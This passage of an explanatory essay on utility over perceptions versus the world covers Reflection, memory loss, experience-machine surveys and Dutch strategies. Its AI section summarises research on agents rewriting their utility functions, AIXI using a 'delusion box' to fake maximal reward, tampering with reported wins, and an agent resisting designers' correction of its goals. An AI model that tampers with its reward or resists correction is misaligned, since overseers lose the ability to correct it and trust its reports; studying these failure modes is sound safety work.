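An agent's expected later estimate can equal her present one even if she never learns the truth, as in the case of Nora's goldfish. Suppose Nora would spot half of all lookalikes. If she asks the neighbour, there is a 0.1 chance that she will come home, notice a strange fish and estimate her utility at 0. Otherwise she will notice nothing, and her credence that the fish is her own will be 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89. Her expected later estimate is 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × (0.8/0.9) = 0.8, the same as her present estimate. She may be fooled about the fish, but she allows for that possibility both before and after the trip.

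Suppose instead that seeing any goldfish in the tank would remove all such doubts, and that she would never spot a lookalike. Her later estimate after asking the neighbour would be 1, compared with 0.9 for the sitter. Under the later-estimate procedure, she should ask the neighbour, although her credence that he will forget is still 0.2.

Calibration is close to *Reflection*, a principle that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984. Reflection requires your present credence in any claim to equal your expected future credence in it. Briggs argues that you should obey Reflection only if you are certain that you will *conditionalise* on true evidence. To conditionalise is to change each credence to the one you previously had on the supposition of that evidence. Briggs derives this result from the rules of probability and some idealisations, namely that you know your own credences,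 that your possible bodies of evidence exclude one another and cover every case, and that you are certain that conditionalising is the right way to learn.

Few people can be certain of all that, but Briggs shows that someone who is nearly certain of conditionalising should come close to obeying Reflection. Similarly, the two procedures in the earlier example nearly agree about option A when the chance of being fooled is small. Their scores for it differ by 7p, which is only 0.07 when that chance is one per cent.

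### Deception and forgotten choices

Expected deception is a reason to discount a future belief, though not always to ignore it. In a case that Briggs takes from Patrick Maher, you are 90 per cent certain that your friend Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. You also know that he is eloquent enough to convince you that he knows. Suppose he will tell you the truth if he does know and will otherwise guess. If you end up certain of heads, the probability of heads by your present lights is

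0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95.

After talking to Persi, you would pay up to $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if the coin landed heads. But if you have to decide now how much your later self may spend, you should set the limit at $95.

Forgetting can make the two procedures give different results even when nobody is deceived. Suppose a deed has a utility of −50, and the agent will afterwards have credence 0.1 that it did the deed, whether or not it did.

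| Option | Present estimate | Predicted later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Do the deed | −50 | 0.1 × (−50) = −5 |
| Refrain | 0 | 0.1 × (−50) = −5 |

The perceived loss is 5 either way, so the deed appears to add no loss under the later-estimate procedure. If it also brought a benefit of 1 that the agent would notice but couldn't trace to its source, the procedure would recommend it, despite a real net loss of 49.

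The later credence in this example may be perfectly calibrated. If the agent does the deed on one in ten such occasions, then 0.1 is the right credence for someone who can't remember whether they did it. The later estimate is 45 too optimistic after the deed and 5 too pessimistic after refraining, and since refraining is nine times as common, the errors cancel. But the agent is choosing whether to do the deed on this occasion, not choosing an average over all such occasions, and after the memory loss it no longer has the information needed to compare the two options.

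William Talbott's case of the forgotten dinner, another of Briggs's examples, has the same structure. You are eating spaghetti, and you know that you will later forget what you ate tonight but remember that you eat spaghetti one night in ten. Your credence that you ate spaghetti tonight will then be 0.1, but that gives you no reason to doubt now that you are eating it.

An agent can lose track of its choice even if its memories are accurate. Briggs describes a case by Frank Arntzenius in which monks toss a fair coin to decide whether you travel to Shangri-La by the mountains or by sea. If you go by sea, they replace your memories with memories of the mountains. If you go by the mountains, they leave your memories alone, but on arrival you can no longer rule out having come by sea, and your credence in each route is 1/2.

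Suppose now that you pick the route yourself, but when you arrive you will still think you are equally likely to have taken either one. If the mountain route is worth 8 to you and the sea route 2, you will later estimate the value of the route you took at 5, whichever you pick, although your present estimates are 8 for the mountain route and 2 for the sea route.

### Changing the function that does the scoring

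The derivation above also assumed that the agent uses the same u before and after it acts. JGWeissman mentions in another footnote that an agent might rewrite CalculateUtility to return a large value for any state of the universe. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) turned this into a formal result in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*. In their model, an agent earns a utility between 0 and 1 at every step, and each future step counts for a fraction γ of the one before. They compared three kinds of agent.

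A *hedonistic* agent scores each future step with the utility function it will have by then. With discount factor γ, it can get the highest possible total, 1/(1 − γ), by adopting a function that always returns 1. A *realistic* agent scores the future with its present function and takes into account how a modification would change its later actions. Suppose an agent playing chess finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function. Let γ = 0.9, and suppose that, by the original function, honest play averages 0.6 a step and careless play after the change averages 0.1. The hedonistic agent values the change at 10 and honest play at 6, so it makes the change. The realistic agent also values honest play at 6 but values the change at only 1, so it keeps its original function.

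The third kind, the *ignorant* agent, also uses its present function, but it predicts its later actions as though the modification won't affect them, so it is indifferent to changes that may ruin its play. An agent using the present-estimate procedure must therefore still consider its predicted future beliefs and goals, because they affect what it will do. For example, if you expect LSQ to make you believe you can fly, you shouldn't believe it now, but you should lock the balcony door.

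Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent that starts with an optimal policy will make only harmless modifications. The proof assumes that the agent knows which of its actions modify it, and that neither its beliefs about the world nor its utility functions depend on the modifications. The proof covers only situations that the agent reaches, and it doesn't rule out tampering with the chess program to make it report wins. If its designers gave it the wrong utility function, a realistic agent will also resist their attempts to correct the mistake.

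### AIXI and the delusion box

Researchers had already studied tampering with reports in work on AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. At each step AIXI acts and receives a percept, which is an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every environment that a computer program could produce, discards those that conflict with its past percepts, and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) describes AIXI as maximising its total future reward, averaged over the percepts that the remaining environments might produce. No real computer could carry out this calculation exactly.

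AIXI calculates with its present beliefs, so it doesn't use the later-estimate procedure. But its reward is part of what it perceives, so its perceptions determine its utility. According to the reference page *Delusion Box*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, argued that AIXI would therefore find ways to control its reward channel.

In 2011, Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, made a similar argument formal. Their *delusion box* is any mechanism that lets an agent alter its percepts before they reach it. Each action has two parts, one that affects the outside environment and one that programs the box. An agent like AIXI can set the box to report the maximum reward of 1 for ever. Let P be its credence that the box exists and r̄ the average reward it expects without using it. Using the box is worth at least P. Not using it is worth at most Pr̄ + (1 − P), even if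 the agent would get full reward wherever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time that

P > Pr̄ + (1 − P), or equivalently P > 1/(2 − r̄).

For r̄ = 0.5 the threshold is 2/3, and for r̄ = 0.9 it is about 0.91. An agent that seeks a goal defined by its observations may need far less evidence. Ring and Orseau halve the value of the goal for each step it takes to reach. If the box can fake success in three steps and real success takes eight, such an agent will use the box once P exceeds 2⁻⁵, or about 3 per cent. They argued that an agent that wants to predict its percepts will also use the box, since the box can make them trivially predictable. An agent that seeks knowledge won't use the box consistently, because it learns nothing from percepts it has programmed itself.

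These arguments assume that the agent has explored enough to be confident that the box exists, that nothing in the outside environment can interfere with the box's program, and that the agent can't die. Ring and Orseau presented most of them informally rather than as complete proofs.

Ring and Orseau point out that the reward-seeking agent can still reason and receive information about the world while it uses the delusion box. It may therefore know that it has faked the reward, but its utility function gives it no reason to avoid doing so. Calculating with present beliefs can't help here, and the agent needs a different utility function.

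### Utility computed from a model of the world

Bill Hibbard proposed such a remedy soon afterwards. In Hibbard (2011), *Model-based Utility Functions*, an agent first learns a model of its environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the states of that model. In one of his two examples, a switch that the agent can observe keeps its position for three steps out of four and is reset at random on the fourth. The agent gets utility 1 whenever it correctly predicts the switch's next position. If it keeps watching, it is right on average

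(3/4) × 1 + (1/4) × (1/2) = 0.875

of the time. If it overwrites its own observations, it can only guess, and its average falls to 0.5. It gains nothing by faking the switch's position, because its model includes the fact that it did so.

As the derivation above shows, this works because the agent's record includes its actions as well as its observations, so it still knows whether it tampered. The agent also judges every possible future with one model, so its expected later estimate equals its present one. Hibbard says that a utility function with no access to the actions couldn't account for the agent losing its view of the environment.

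Hibbard gives two examples but no general theorem. Designers must describe what they care about before the agent has learned its model, and the description may match nothing in the model, or more than one thing. In a fully predictable world, an agent with an accurate model also has no need to keep observing, so losing information is no longer a reason to avoid the box.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) sets out further conditions for rewards based on an agent's beliefs. The program that assigns the reward must be able to read those beliefs correctly. If one version of the agent writes 90 per cent confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1) and an updated version writes the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward program will encourage opposite behaviour. The agent's observations must also sometimes reveal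 whether it has done the task, because otherwise its beliefs can't show this either.

### Recent work on utility over histories

AIXI remains a theoretical benchmark. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that no other agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments using AIXI's own weights, although another agent may do better in a particular environment. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that with badly chosen weights, AIXI may never act optimally.

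Other work replaces the reward with a more general utility function. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) uses a function of the agent's whole sequence of perceptions, although de Blanc had argued that same year that utility can depend on more than perceptions. De Blanc showed that if such a function has no upper or lower limit, then under certain assumptions the expected utility of every policy is undefined.

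*Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives the broadest version so far, in which utility can depend on the entire history of actions and percepts. A designer can give a low score to histories in which the agent uses a delusion box, even if the percepts look excellent. But two outcomes with the same history must get the same score. If Nora were such an agent and never detected the switch, the kept and swapped outcomes would share a history, and she could score that history only by estimating how likely each outcome was.

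Wyeth and Hutter prove that an optimal policy exists if the utility function is *continuous*, which roughly means that events in the distant future can make only a small difference to utility. To show why some such condition is needed, they describe an agent that can press a button once, earning a reward of 1 − 1/t if it presses at step t. Pressing at step 10 earns 0.9 and at step 11 about 0.91, so waiting one more step is always better, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing.

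Wyeth and Hutter also had to decide how to score a history that stops. Some of the hypotheses that AIXI considers assign the possible next percepts a total probability of less than 1, and no algorithm can filter out all of these hypotheses. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the agent dies. Wyeth and Hutter find it equally natural to interpret it as ignorance about what comes next, and they explore a cautious rule that assumes the worst continuation.

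The two readings can lead to opposite choices. In one of their examples, a safe action gives a reward of 1 at each step, and a risky action gives 2 but has a one-in-two chance of ending the interaction before that reward arrives. The reward at step t is multiplied by 2⁻ᵗ. Always playing safe is worth 1. If the interaction ending means death and no further reward, always taking the risk is worth 2/3, so the agent should play safe. If it means only that the agent can't predict what follows, the worst continuation still gives 1 a step, the smallest reward in this environment. Always taking the risk is then worth 4/3, so the agent should take it.

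## Using memory loss to test what an agent cares about

Nora's and Paul's values were given, but with a real person we have to find out what their utility depends on. One strict preference between two outcomes they would perceive alike is enough to show that their utility isn't perception-determined. A story about amnesia or deception can provide such a pair of outcomes.

1. Choose whether to test for whole-experience or final-memory utility.
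2. Describe two outcomes that match in everything this kind of utility counts and differ in one other respect.
3. Before any forgetting or deception begins, ask which outcome the person would choose if they could have either for certain.
4. If they prefer one, use a gamble to measure by how much.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan's story of a deceived businessman, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, fits these steps well. In one life, the businessman's family loves him and his colleagues respect him. In the other, he has exactly the same experiences, but everyone is pretending for personal gain. Suppose you prefer the first life and assign it utility 1, and assign utility 0 to a life in which he loses his family and career and knows it. If you are indifferent between the deceived life for certain and a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of the first life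 and a 15 per cent chance of ruin, the deceived life has utility 0.85. The undetected deception therefore lowers utility by 0.15.

Indifference proves much less, because someone who doesn't mind the deception may still care about something the story doesn't change, such as whether their children outlive them.

Distinguishing final-memory, whole-experience and world-determined utility requires two kinds of comparison. In the businessman's case, all the experiences match, so a preference for the honest life rules out both kinds of perception-determined utility. In the other kind of comparison, the final memories match but the outcomes differ in an experience that the person forgets, such as an hour of pain. A preference here rules out only final-memory utility. It doesn't show that the person cares only about experiences, because a forgotten pain is also an event in the world, and someone with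 world-determined utility can object to it.

The table applies the three positions to the cases in this section. We can't apply world-determined utility until we know what the person values, so the last column assumes someone who cares about their own pleasure and pain but also cares a good deal about other people and about living in the real world.

| Case | Final-memory | Whole-experience | World-determined |
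|---|---|---|---|
| Kill someone for $100, then forget it | Accept | Refuse if the act is distressing enough | Refuse |
| Pill A (friend lives, you think he died) or pill B (the reverse) | B | B | A |
| Painful surgery: a free amnesia drug or a costly anaesthetic | Amnesia drug | Anaesthetic | Anaesthetic |
| A holiday that you will forget | Worth nothing | Worth the pleasure while it lasts | The same, plus any good it does |
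| Ten hours of surgery yesterday or one hour tomorrow, both forgotten | Indifferent | One hour tomorrow | One hour tomorrow |
| A machine life more pleasant than real life | Machine | Machine | Depends on how much more pleasant |
| A machine life exactly as pleasant as real life | Indifferent | Indifferent | Real life |

### Killing for money and forgetting it

A reader of *The Domain of Your Utility Function* asked whether you would kill someone for $100 if the person making the offer would then drug or hypnotise you so that you forgot the killing and could never find out about it. The reader expected people with perception-determined utility to accept and everyone else to refuse.

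That does not follow, because whole-experience utility counts the horror you feel during the act. Suppose the $100 is worth 1 to you, the distress −20 and the victim's death −1,000. The offer is then worth 1 on final-memory utility, −19 on whole-experience utility and −1,019 on world-determined utility, so refusing it rules out only final-memory utility. To separate the other two, the hypnotist could make you kill the victim in your sleep. Whole-experience utility would then favour accepting, ignoring any distress you feel while deciding, but world-determined utility would still be −999.

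Most replies were about the offer itself. One commenter wouldn't trust anybody who proposed it, because making the consequences of a murder go away ought to cost at least a few thousand dollars, and it would be strange to then pay the killer so little. Another said hardly anyone would say yes, because that would mean caring more about looking honest than about not looking like a future murderer. The reader who posed the question then changed it from what you would say to what you would do. They added that they would normally rule out any other consequences for you, and that the sum could go up for people who are already rich.

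One commenter knew many people likely to say yes for $100,000 and a few likely to for $1,000, and attributed the difference to their wealth. But an agent with final-memory utility should accept any sum large enough to notice, because the money is the only difference left afterwards. Someone who would refuse $1,000 and take $100,000 therefore cares about the distress, the victim or the risk of getting caught, though we can't tell which from the price alone.

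Choosing between the two pills gives stronger evidence that you care about the world as well as your own experience. Pill A leaves you grieving for a friend who is alive, so if you choose it, you accept a worse experience for his sake. You can't be doing it for thanks, since no one would ever thank you. You might still choose A to avoid a moment of guilt on swallowing B, but that guilt would have to outweigh years of grief.

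### Pain and pleasure that leave no memory

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman asks readers to imagine an operation during which they will be awake, scream in pain and beg the surgeon to stop. Afterwards, a drug will erase every memory of it. Kahneman found most people surprisingly indifferent. He pitied the self who would suffer, but no more than he would pity a stranger.

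We can test this by asking how much someone would pay for a real anaesthetic instead of the amnesia drug. If the pain has utility −20 and the fee −3, someone who maximizes whole-experience utility will pay, while someone who maximizes final-memory utility will keep the money, because they would remember nothing of either operation. Reported indifference to the pain is weaker evidence of final-memory utility than a refusal to pay, because people can easily dismiss a pain they can't imagine clearly.

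In Kahneman's other case, you lose all your photographs at the end of a holiday and a drug wipes out your memories of it. He asks how much you would pay for this holiday compared with an ordinary one. Offering less doesn't show that someone has final-memory utility, because whole-experience utility also counts the pleasure of remembering. If the holiday brings 10 units of pleasure while it lasts and 4 more in recollection, losing the memories lowers its value from 14 to 10. Only someone who would pay nothing is treating the forgotten days as worthless.

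In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Peter Wakker and Rakesh Sarin named the two quantities involved. *Decision utility* is the weight an outcome carries in someone's choices, and it is what von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem measures. *Experienced utility* is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is close to what the philosopher Jeremy Bentham meant by utility. The paper also distinguishes the total of experienced utility, added up moment by moment, from the rating a person gives in retrospect.

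An experience can contain more total pain than another and still be rated less painful afterwards. In 1993, Kahneman, Barbara Fredrickson and colleagues had 32 students hold one hand in water at 14°C for 60 seconds. Another trial began the same way but lasted 30 seconds longer, while the water warmed to a still unpleasant 15°C. Asked which trial they would repeat, 69 per cent of the students chose the longer one. Suppose the pain is 8 out of 10 for the first minute and then falls steadily to 5. The short trial adds up to 60 × 8 = 480 units of pain and the long one to 480 + 30 × 6.5 = 675. But if people remember roughly the average of the worst moment and the last, they will rate the short trial 8 and the long one 6.5.

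Donald Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) found something similar in 154 patients who reported their pain every minute during a colonoscopy. The patients' later ratings followed the pain at the worst moment and in the last few minutes, and had almost nothing to do with how long the procedure took. In a 2003 randomised trial of 682 patients, Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman had doctors give half of the patients a slightly longer procedure by leaving the tip of the instrument in place for a short while at the end. Those patients had some extra mild discomfort, but remembered the whole procedure as less unpleasant than the other patients did.

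The students chose the trial with more pain and a better memory. They may have had final-memory utility, or they may have wanted as little pain as possible and misremembered which trial had hurt less. Their choice alone is therefore not enough to establish what they valued. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter could show them the minute-by-minute record before they chose. Anyone who still picked the longer trial for the sake of the memory would be knowingly giving up total comfort.

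### The patient who doesn't know when it is

Derek Parfit's hospital case adds self-locating uncertainty to the forgotten operation. In the version presented in *Pain in the Past and Pleasure in the Future* (Lee 2020), you wake in hospital and can't tell whether you are the patient who had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or the one who will have one hour of it tomorrow. The surgery has to be done without anaesthetic, and a drug afterwards makes patients forget the last few hours. Parfit predicted that, while a nurse went to check, people would hope to be the patient who had already had the ten hours.

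None of the three positions supports that hope. Under final-memory utility, you should be indifferent, because neither patient will remember anything. Under whole-experience utility, ten hours of pain are ten times as bad as one, whenever they happen. Parfit (1984) attributed such hopes to a bias towards the future: people want their pains behind them and their pleasures ahead.

We can represent this hope with a utility function that counts only future experiences. The ten-hour patient then scores 0 and the one-hour patient −1. But the score of the same life now depends on the date. Two days earlier, with either operation still ahead, the function would have given −10 and −1, and you would have chosen the single hour. If we use forgotten pain in a test, we must therefore specify when the person answers. The surgery with a choice of drugs avoids this complication because all of the pain is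 in the future.

The patient is also hoping rather than choosing, since nobody can choose which operation they had yesterday, and this seems to matter. *Future bias in action* surveyed 1,462 people, who showed significantly less future bias in scenarios where they could affect their own past experiences. *Why are people so darn past biased?* set out to replicate an earlier study with a different method. It found far more of the opposite preference than that study had, and argues that this limits how far Parfit's case generalises. The hospital case is therefore poor evidence that people regard forgotten pain as harmless.

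### The experience machine

The most thoroughly surveyed case is the *experience machine*, which the philosopher Robert Nozick described in 1974 and again in 1989. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain and seem to be writing a great novel or making a friend. In the 1989 version, you choose once, for the rest of your life, and then forget having chosen. Nozick expected most people to refuse. Philosophers long treated the refusal as a refutation of *hedonism* about well-being, the view that only pleasure and pain make a life good or bad for the person living it.

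Nozick's machine offers more pleasure than real life does, so his case isn't a matched pair. If the machine adds g units of pleasure and contact with reality is worth r units to you, you should refuse when r > g, so refusing shows that you value reality a lot. Someone who plugs in may still care about reality to some extent, because accepting shows only that r is less than g.

In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2013) gave Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, and 66 (84 per cent) preferred reality. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a shorter version in 2018 and found that 71 per cent preferred reality. When they replaced the machine with a pill that makes people feel good without changing what they perceive, the share choosing pleasure rose from 29 to 53 per cent. But the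 pill tests a different value, because someone who takes it stays in the real world and gives up only feelings that suit the situation.

de Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, suspected that people simply dislike leaving the life they have. He reversed the story and told students that they were already in a machine, then asked whether they wanted to unplug. The Chronicle of Higher Education describes the three versions. One group heard nothing about their real life, another that they were really in a maximum security prison, and a third that they were really a multimillionaire artist in Monaco. Even in the third group, half would have stayed in the machine.

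This kind of attachment is called *status quo bias*, and psychologists have found it in many other decisions. *Revisiting status quo bias* reports two preregistered experiments, with 311 and 316 Americans, that reproduced it in three of four classic scenarios. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, explains that people value a possible gain about half as much as avoiding an equal loss. Suppose a hedonist, who cares only about pleasure, has a life worth 6 and could swap it for one worth 10. If they count the new life at half its value, it scores 5, so they keep the old one. A hedonist with this bias would therefore refuse either to plug into the machine or to unplug from it for the better life.

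To reduce the bias, Weijers changed Nozick's story in stages. Removing distractions raised the share in favour of the machine by 16 percentage points. Asking about a stranger, Boris, instead of oneself added 12 points, and saying that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine added another 12. By then about 55 per cent thought Boris should choose the machine.

But Boris also had nearly all of his best experiences in the machine. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that people could value reality and still recommend the machine to him because they think a great deal of pleasure outweighs it. De Brigard's results suggest the same, since far more people would leave the machine for Monaco than for prison. Rowland therefore rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way and had enjoyed both halves of his past equally. Of 81 people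 recruited online, 73 chose real life for him. Seven of the other eight gave explanations showing that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

| Survey | Choice | People | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's 1974 machine | 79 students | 84% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine, real life not described | 24 students | 54% |
| De Brigard | Leave the machine for prison | 24 students | 13% |
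| De Brigard | Leave the machine for Monaco | 24 students | 50% |
| Weijers | Boris, happier in the machine | 77 students | 45% |
| Rowland | Boris, equally happy either way | 81 online | 90% |

De Brigard's groups were small. With 24 people, a result of 50 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 points either way. He also never gave his students Nozick's original version, so any comparison with Weijers's 84 per cent compares different populations. Using students may not be a serious problem in itself, because Basil Smith asked a more varied group in two countries a question much like one of de Brigard's and got a result within 12 points of his.

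Smith raised a different objection, that anyone who leaves de Brigard's machine also loses all their relationships. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, tested how much relationships matter. Of 140 Americans recruited online, 42 per cent thought they should accept a permanent place in a machine. Another 101 people read the same story with one addition, that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way. Of these, 68 per cent would accept. Much of what people mean by reality may therefore be the company of particular people. But a hedonist can explain the result by loneliness, because the addition also makes staying outside less pleasant.

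### Whether the answers can be trusted

Rowland's study gave people no way to say that Boris's two lives were equally good, a flaw that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says severely undermines it. Of the 81 participants, 73 chose reality and eight chose the machine. Rowland replies that people who saw no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 said they would have ticked "no difference". Even if all eight votes for the machine came from people who saw no difference, an even split would mean there were only about 16 such people, leaving about 65 with a real preference for reality.

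But they might not have split evenly. If people can choose reality without giving up any pleasure, even a convinced hedonist has a reason to choose it, in case hedonism is wrong. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that reality is worth 0, and otherwise thinks it is worth 5, should value it at 0.01 × 5 = 0.05 and choose it every time. Rowland's result therefore doesn't show how much people value reality, which critics call the *freebie problem*. Nozick's original case is less vulnerable to this problem because people have to give up pleasure to stay in the real world, but their answers are more open to bias.

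Some respondents also don't accept the scenario as described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34 per cent of those who turned down Nozick's machine in Weijers's survey disregarded something it stipulated, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Weijers thought that another 10 per cent had added details of their own. If these groups don't overlap, about 29 of the 66 refusals are suspect. Without them, there are 37 refusals and 13 acceptances, so 74 per cent still prefer reality, although some of the 13 may have misread the scenario too. Philosophical training doesn't seem to help much. Guido Löhr found such failures in 46 per cent of the philosophers who chose reality and 39 per cent of the laypeople.

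Doubts about the amnesia are harder to dismiss. Christopher Belshaw argues that an ordinary person who suddenly seemed to rival Proust would find this odd unless the machine had drastically altered their memories. Ben Bramble worries that the person in the tank would then be someone else. If so, entering the machine means dying, and an agent with whole-experience utility could also refuse it for that reason. The encyclopedia answers that Nozick's story implies that you survive. Still, a test works better when it involves less forgetting, and an operation that leaves a memory gap of a few hours doesn't raise this doubt.

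Respondents' wish to look decent could distort their answers about murder more than their answers about experience machines. Weijers's surveys were anonymous, and a respondent loses nothing by advising Boris to plug in. But even anonymous respondents may want to think well of themselves, and no questionnaire can remove that motive.

Moral concerns need different treatment here than in the debate about hedonism. Some people turned down Nozick's experience machine because they had responsibilities to others, and one philosopher refused because he couldn't ignore his girlfriend's sadness. The encyclopedia counts such answers as failures to follow the rules, since Nozick's question was about the person's own good. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer suspect that moral views also affect how people compare a real life with an equally pleasant one in the machine, because the real life contributes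 something to the world. As *Freebie Problem* (Weijers and Nicholls 2018) describes it, Eden Lin's version of that comparison specifies that nobody cares about or depends on the person in the machine.

A utility function covers everything that affects someone's choices, including concern for other people. Refusing the machine for a partner's sake is therefore good evidence of world-determined utility, provided the person believes the partner would suffer. Someone could sincerely tell Weijers that the machine was best for Boris and still turn it down themselves because of a promise.

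### The hedonist's reply

Hedonists can accept that most people prefer reality but deny that reality is good for them. Most people also want wealth, and it doesn't follow that wealth is good in itself. Matthew Silverstein also argues that pleasure produces the preference for reality, because pleasure shapes all our desires. The encyclopedia's objection is that this argument depends on the claim that people are ultimately motivated only by pleasure, and refusing the machine looks like a counterexample. To keep the claim, hedonists have to suppose that people who knowingly give up pleasure unconsciously desire it.

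Silverstein could be right about where the preference comes from, but that would not change what the preference is for. Even if you came to care about your friend because you enjoyed his company, you can still choose pill A, which ensures that you will never enjoy it again. The utility function in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem represents your present preferences, whatever their history, and your choice of pill A makes that function world-determined.

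The hedonist may answer that you would be better off without such preferences, and offer you a drug that removes your concern for reality before you enter the machine. Suppose your real life contains 6 units of pleasure, the machine would give you 10, and you now value contact with reality at 7. Your present utility function assigns 13 to staying and 10 to taking the drug and entering the machine, so you should refuse both. After taking the drug, you would score the same two lives at 6 and 10, and be glad you took it. The hedonist thinks the later scores are the right ones, but that is a claim about what you ought to want, which the axioms neither support nor rule out.

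## Checking whether the axioms hold for perceptions and for locations

The axioms apply to lotteries over any kind of prize, so an agent that cares only about what it perceives should be able to use perceptions as the prizes. We replace each outcome in a lottery with what the agent would perceive, and add the probabilities of outcomes it would perceive alike. For Nora, asking the neighbour was the lottery (kept 0.8, paid 0, swapped 0.2), which becomes a certainty of "a goldfish and no bill". The agent must then be able to compare any two of these new lotteries, rank them without cycles, and satisfy the other axioms.

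The ranking of the lists has to come from the agent's preferences between options. If o(L) is the list of perceptions for lottery L, the obvious rule is that o(L) ranks at least as high as o(M) exactly when L ≽ M. But many lotteries can share one list. The rule gives a consistent answer only if the agent is indifferent between all of them, and in particular between any two outcomes that it perceives alike:

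if o(x) = o(x′), then x ~ x′.

*The Invention of the Independence Condition for Preferences* (Fishburn and Wakker, 1995) explains the general principle with masses. We can add masses, and not just join objects, because swapping an object for another of the same mass never changes the total mass. Von Neumann and Morgenstern relied on the same principle when they mixed classes of equally good lotteries instead of single lotteries. Their 1944 axioms don't list independence because mixing classes already assumes a form of it, namely that swapping a lottery for an equally good one leaves a mixture equally good.

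Forgotten pain violates the condition for perceptions. In the surgery case, the anaesthetic and the amnesia drug leave the same final memory, m. An agent that prefers the painless operation would have to prefer m to m, which is impossible because preferring A to B means A ≽ B and not B ≽ A. If the pain has utility −20, v(m) would have to be both 0 and −20.

The failure arises before the independence axiom can apply, because that axiom compares mixtures and so needs a ranking of the things in them. The agent has no ranking of final memories, so the restated axioms have nothing to apply to and, strictly speaking, the agent doesn't violate them.

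Counting the whole stream of experience solves this case, because the two operations now give "no pain, then m" and "pain, then m", which the agent can rank like any other prizes. It doesn't solve the case of the two pills, where pill A saves your friend but leaves you mourning him, and pill B lets him die but leaves you happily deceived. If pill A fails, you mourn a friend who really is dead, but your stream of experience, g, is the same as if the pill had worked. Since you want it to work, you would have to prefer g to g.

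Pill B leads to another contradiction. Let h be the stream it produces. If you choose a working pill A over pill B, g must rank above h. But a failed pill A is worse than pill B, because your friend dies and you grieve as well, so h must rank above g.

Suppose an agent obeys the original axioms and its utility is perception-determined. Independence then lets us swap any prize in a lottery for one the agent perceives alike without changing the lottery's value. All lotteries with the same list of perceptions are therefore equally good, and the restated axioms hold. So for an agent that obeys the original axioms, the restated ones hold exactly when its utility is perception-determined.

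### What a forgetful agent can lose

A common argument for the axioms is that others can exploit anyone who breaks them. Stuart Armstrong's *Anthropic decision theory* (2011) connects the independence axiom with the worry that if an agent's preferences change predictably, outsiders may be able to profit by trading something back and forth with it. Someone who cares about forgotten pain may seem easy to exploit in this way.

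Suppose she pays a fee worth 3 units of utility for the anaesthetic. By her own standard she gains 17, though a critic who counts only final memories will say that she lost 3. The seller can charge her again at every operation, but each time she gets something she wants more than the money. As long as her beliefs stay the same, every trade she accepts raises her expected utility, so no series of trades can bring her back to the same outcome with less money.

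A dishonest seller could take the fee and give her only the amnesia drug. She would be at −23 instead of −3, and would never know. By the critic's standard, she loses 3 in both cases, so that standard can't distinguish the fraud from the honest sale. She can be cheated because she can't check what she bought, which has nothing to do with whether her preferences are consistent.

Forgetting also changes her credences, which can expose her to a *Dutch strategy*, a set of bets made at different times, each of which she considers fair but which together guarantee a loss. *How to lose your memory without losing your money* (Bradley 2024) gives an example with two bets on tomorrow's weather.

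| Bet | If cloudy | If not cloudy |
|---|---|---|
| Against cloud, accepted at credence 0.5 in cloud | −£5 | +£5 |
| On cloud, accepted at credence 0.9 in cloud | +£2 | −£9 |
| Both together | −£3 | −£4 |

Anyone whose credence moves between 0.5 and 0.9 could end up with both bets, including people who learn something, such as a weather forecast. David Christensen concluded in 1991 that losing money this way is not a sign of irrationality.

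Bradley agrees about learning and forgetting, but thinks the loss depends on the agent not seeing the whole scheme. In an *explicit* Dutch strategy, the agent knows the terms of all the bets whenever she makes one of them, and knows that they belong together. Suppose she bets on cloud at credence 0.9, forgets why, and drops to 0.5. If someone now offers the bet against cloud and she knows that it completes the set, she can infer that she bet on cloud when she was better informed. She should therefore raise her credence. At credence c, the new bet is worth

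5(1 − c) − 5c = 5 − 10c

pounds, so any rise above 0.5 is enough to make her refuse it.

William Talbott's forgotten spaghetti dinner works the same way. Tonight you would pay $99 for a ticket that pays $100 if you are eating spaghetti. Once you have forgotten and your credence is down to 0.1, you would sell someone else a second ticket on the same dinner for $11. The $100 payments cancel, and you lose $88 whatever you ate. But if you find the receipt for the first ticket, you will realise that you must have been nearly certain you were eating spaghetti, and you won't sell the second for so little. Frank Arntzenius's traveller to Shangri-La could likewise work out which route she took from a receipt that the monks couldn't tamper with.

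Without the receipt, a bookmaker who remembers the first bet can still take your money, which is a loss by your own standard. But you would risk the same loss by betting against anyone who knew more than you, and Bradley points out that a bookmaker who had forgotten as much as you wouldn't know which side of the bet to offer.

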